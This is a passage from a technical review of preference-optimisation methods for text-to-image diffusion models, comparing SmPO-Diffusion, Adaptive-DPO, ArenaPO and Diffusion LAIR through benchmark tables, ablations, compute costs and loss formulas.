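On SD1.5, SmPO-Diffusion's large gains in preference scores came with little improvement on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) lists GenEval results for several methods, taken from another 2026 paper, *CRAFT*. SmPO-Diffusion scored 42.9% on SD1.5, compared with 42.4% for the original model and 43.3% for Diffusion-DPO. Its accuracy in counting objects fell from 36.6% to 32.2%. On SDXL, it scored 57.9%, ahead of the original model at 55.1% and Diffusion-DPO at 57.2%.

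Lu and colleagues also asked six people to compare pictures from four SDXL models on 50 prompts. For overall quality, 72% of the choices went to SmPO-Diffusion, 22% to Diffusion-DPO, and 3% each to MaPO and the original model. SmPO-Diffusion also received 63% of the choices for visual appeal and 67% for fit with the prompt. Its lead is convincing for these prompts, but six people are too few to represent the varied tastes that motivate the method, and the study did not include a version of the method without smoothing.

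Training with SmPO-Diffusion took much less computation than with the other methods. On SDXL, it needed 150.8 GPU-hours, compared with 976 for Diffusion-DPO and 834.4 for MaPO. On SD1.5, it needed 41.3 GPU-hours, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO and 1,056 for Diffusion-KTO.

Inversion slows each training step because the network has to process every picture several more times. The SD1.5 run took 27.8 GPU-hours with at most two inversion steps and 67.3 with 19. The overall saving must therefore come mainly from needing fewer training steps. Lu and colleagues attribute the saving to both the modelling of preferences and the better estimate of the path, but they give no training times for a version without smoothing. The faster convergence of Inversion-DPO suggests that inversion accounts for much of the saving.

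### How much smoothing contributes

Lu and colleagues added the components to Diffusion-DPO one at a time on SD1.5.

| Version | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.195 | 5.530 | 35.58 |
| With inversion | 21.72 | 28.71 | 0.761 | 5.748 | 36.41 |
| With ReNoise | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.778 | 5.786 | 36.73 |
| With smoothing | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |
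| **Smoothing's share of the total gain** | 27% | 7% | 16% | 15% | 29% |

On HPSv2.1, smoothing adds 0.30 of the total 4.20 gain, while inversion alone adds 3.60. Inversion contributes the most on all five scorers, accounting for between 52% and 86% of the gain.

The shares depend on the order in which the components were added. Smoothing was added last, when the model was already much better, and Lu and colleagues did not test it with ordinary random noise, where it might add more. The first row has the same scores as the Diffusion-DPO model in the main comparison, so inversion's share may include the effects of other differences between the two training runs.

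The smoothing step also includes PickScore's relabelling, and none of Lu and colleagues' experiments separates the two effects.

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a rough estimate of what relabelling can do by itself. They relabelled each Pick-a-Pic pair by majority vote among the original human label and four scorers, including PickScore, then trained SD1.5 on the result with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. On 400 HPD v2 prompts, PickScore rose from 21.41 to 21.80 and ImageReward from 0.19 to 0.46. These gains of 0.39 and 0.27 are larger than the 0.21 and 0.11 that smoothing added in SmPO-Diffusion. The starting model was weaker, so it had more room to improve, but relabelling could plausibly explain much of the gain from smoothing.

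*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* reports a related test of its method, Diffusion LAIR, which trains on lists of pictures with PickScore ratings. When Wang and colleagues kept only the identity of the top picture in each list, the model still achieved between 86% and 95% of the full method's improvement over SD1.5, depending on the scorer. LAIR's loss differs from the SmPO loss, but here too, most of the improvement came from knowing which picture PickScore ranks first, and the sizes of the score differences supplied the rest.

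The choice of settings is another complication. The loss depends on γ and β only through their product, so the next table lists Lu and colleagues' runs in order of that product. The fourth column is based on the assumption that the learning rate is inversely proportional to β.

| γ | β | γ × β | Relative learning rate | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 21.71 | 28.50 | 0.775 |
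| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 21.94 | 28.57 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 21.98 | 28.69 | 0.831 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0.67 | 21.95 | 29.13 | 0.850 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 21.96 | 29.27 | 0.854 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.4 | 21.90 | 29.12 | 0.831 |

The second and third runs have the same objective, but their ImageReward scores differ by more than half the gain from smoothing in the previous table.

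Scores peak at a product of 20,000. The run with γ = 2 did worse than the binary version with ReNoise on all five scorers, including PickScore. Lu and colleagues do not report a similar search over β for the binary version, so they compare a tuned smoothed loss with a binary loss that may not have had its best setting.

When γ was raised from 10 to 20, PickScore fell from 22.08 to 21.96, and the other scores fell too. The paper suggests that too large a γ over-optimises the reward model, but in that case PickScore would have kept rising while the other scores fell. A larger γ also makes the gradient of a confident pair fade after a smaller change in the model, so training that changed the model too little would explain the decline at least as well.

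### Does smoothing reduce over-optimisation?

Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "effectively mitigates issues of excessive optimization", but they report scores only for finished models, not during training. They also do not measure how quality changes with distance from the reference model, or report FID or variety. A higher final score could come from less over-optimisation or from faster learning.

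The FID measurements described earlier included InPO, a method by several of the same researchers that uses inversion without smoothed labels. Its FID also rose during training, so inversion does not seem to prevent the drift. The comparison did not include SmPO-Diffusion, so it cannot show whether adding smoothed labels would help.

The most relevant evidence in Lu and colleagues' own experiments comes from replacing PickScore with other scorers when making the labels.

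| Scorer that made the labels | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (binary labels, with ReNoise) | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.778 | 5.786 | 36.73 |
| PickScore | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |
| HPSv2.1 | 21.87 | 29.50 | 0.889 | 5.790 | 36.81 |
| ImageReward | 21.77 | 28.98 | 0.864 | 5.766 | 36.71 |
| Aesthetic classifier | 22.01 | 29.26 | 0.832 | 5.958 | 36.16 |
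| CLIP | 21.78 | 28.77 | 0.843 | 5.759 | 37.08 |

Labels from the aesthetic classifier produced the pictures that scored highest on that classifier, but their CLIP score was well below that of the binary version, meaning they matched their prompts less closely. This mild form of reward hacking occurred even with smoothed labels. Smoothing reduces the influence of pairs with similar scores, but it can't correct a scorer that doesn't measure something people care about.

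ImageReward scores improved with every set of smoothed labels, which is some evidence for smoothing. Gains on the other metrics depended more on which scorer produced the labels. With labels from HPSv2.1, for example, PickScore was no better than with binary labels.

### Adaptive-DPO and minority labels

SmPO-Diffusion replaces a person's choice whenever PickScore disagrees with it. Adaptive-DPO, proposed in *When Preferences Diverge*, keeps the human label but reduces its weight if it seems to express a minority view. Zhang and colleagues count both mistakes and unusual tastes as minority views. In one Pick-a-Pic example, the prompt asks for a girl who used to be a cat. The user chose the picture on the right, but 18 of the 25 people the researchers asked preferred the one on the left. Adaptive-DPO is designed to give such a label less weight, even though the user made no mistake.

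Adaptive-DPO uses no external scorer. It compares the current model with averaged versions from earlier in training and computes two numbers for each pair. The first, c, is the average probability that these versions assign to the label being wrong. The second, s, is the variance of their log-ratio gaps. On SD1.5 the pair's weight is

W = 1 / (1 + 10 · c · s).

If c = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the weight falls to 0.18. Another term sets a wider target gap for pairs that seem to have majority labels, but it made little difference in tests.

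Because the formula multiplies c by s, it mainly suppresses pairs on which the model keeps changing its prediction. If every version is equally confident that a label is wrong, so that c = 0.9 but s is only 0.01, the weight is 0.92 and the label keeps nearly all its influence. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, pairs with higher values of c · s included a larger proportion of reversed labels, so the product gives some indication of which labels are wrong. However, it can't distinguish an error from a sincere minority preference.

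The next table gives ImageReward scores for SD1.5 after Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the Pick-a-Pic labels at random.

| Labels reversed | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO trained with 30% of labels reversed still scored higher than Diffusion-DPO trained with the original labels. This is good evidence that Adaptive-DPO protects against random errors. However, reversed labels are a poor imitation of minority taste, because real tastes form patterns that a model can learn, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge.

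With the original labels, the size of the benefit depended on the model. On HPD v2 prompts, SD1.5 had an ImageReward score of 0.53 with Adaptive-DPO, 0.30 with robust DPO and 0.19 with Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL, the scores were 1.10, 1.09 and 0.99, so Adaptive-DPO had almost no advantage over robust DPO. The scorers learned from pooled preferences, so all these tests favour agreement with the majority and cannot measure what people in the minority lost.

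### Quality gaps from an arena

*Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ArenaPO, which estimates the strength of a preference from the generators that made the two pictures. ArenaPO treats every Pick-a-Pic comparison as a match between two generators and gives each generator a rating μ with an uncertainty σ. It then treats a picture's quality as a random draw from its generator's bell curve.

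If D is the quality of the winner minus that of the loser, D has mean m = μ_w − μ_l and standard deviation v = √(σ_w² + σ_l²). Since people preferred the winner, the method assumes that D is positive and computes its expected value:

E[D | D > 0] = m + v · φ(m/v) / Φ(m/v),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ its cumulative distribution. When a generator rated 28.21 beat one rated 23.41, the estimated gap was 4.80. When one rated 22.97 beat one rated 26.59, it was 0.32.

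ArenaPO subtracts a multiple of this gap from the implicit reward gap inside the logistic function, so the implicit rewards must be further apart when the estimated gap is larger. With β = 2,000 and Li and colleagues' multiplier of 0.001, the two estimates become margins of 9.6 and 0.64. The expected win then starts with a weight of almost 1 and the upset with 0.65, whereas both start at 0.5 in Diffusion-DPO.

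A vote for the weaker generator's picture therefore still favours that picture in training. It initially counts for more than in ordinary DPO, but for less than a vote for the stronger generator. This treats unusual tastes more generously than Adaptive-DPO does. But the estimate does not depend on the particular pictures or the prompt. If a weak generator produces an excellent picture that everyone prefers, the method still treats the win as narrow. The bell curves also seem too narrow to describe individual pictures. Taken literally, they give the generator rated 22.97 a 0.1% chance of beating the one rated 26.59.

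A fixed margin gives most of the improvement without these estimates. On SD1.5, Li and colleagues compared ArenaPO with versions that used the same margin for every pair. ImageReward rose from 0.17 with Diffusion-DPO to 0.65 with the best fixed margin and 0.69 with ArenaPO. For PickScore, the figures were 21.31, 21.74 and 21.84. The fixed margin therefore accounts for 92% of the gain on ImageReward and 81% on PickScore, although Li and colleagues call its benefit limited.

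### Learning from lists of pictures

Many Pick-a-Pic prompts have more than two pictures. Diffusion LAIR collects all the pictures for a prompt, scores them with PickScore and trains on the whole list. A softmax turns the scores into shares p_i, and subtracting the average share gives each of the N pictures a weight w_i = p_i − 1/N. If d_i measures how much better the current model denoises picture i than the reference model does, the loss is

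L = −Σ w_i · d_i + (λ/N) · Σ d_i²,

and it has its minimum at d_i = N · w_i / (2λ).

For three pictures with scores of 22, 21 and 20, an unscaled softmax gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. With λ = 1, the targets are 0.50, −0.13 and −0.36. The model should get better at the first picture and worse at the other two, but only by these amounts.

For a list of two pictures, the target for d₁ − d₂ is (2p̂ − 1)/λ, where p̂ is the better picture's share. This has the same form as the target in conservative IPO. LAIR is thus a smoothed method with a finite target, which SmPO-Diffusion lacks. LAIR also sets a separate target for each picture, so the loss does not reward a model for getting worse at both pictures but more so at the less preferred one.

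LAIR's results are strong for a method trained only on PickScore ratings. With SD1.5, it scored 51.4% on GenEval, well above SmPO-Diffusion and Diffusion-DPO, and its counting score rose from 36.6% to 45.6%. With SDXL, it scored 59.2%, although its counting score fell from 42.8% to 39.7%. Training used no inversion and took about 24 GPU-hours on SD1.5 and 140 on SDXL, close to the figures for SmPO-Diffusion.

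LAIR gives dissenting votes the least direct influence of the three methods. It discards all the human choices in its training set and uses PickScore's ratings instead. If PickScore gives the picture on the left a higher rating, in line with the 18 people who preferred it, the user who chose the other one affects training only through whatever small effect that choice had on PickScore's own training.
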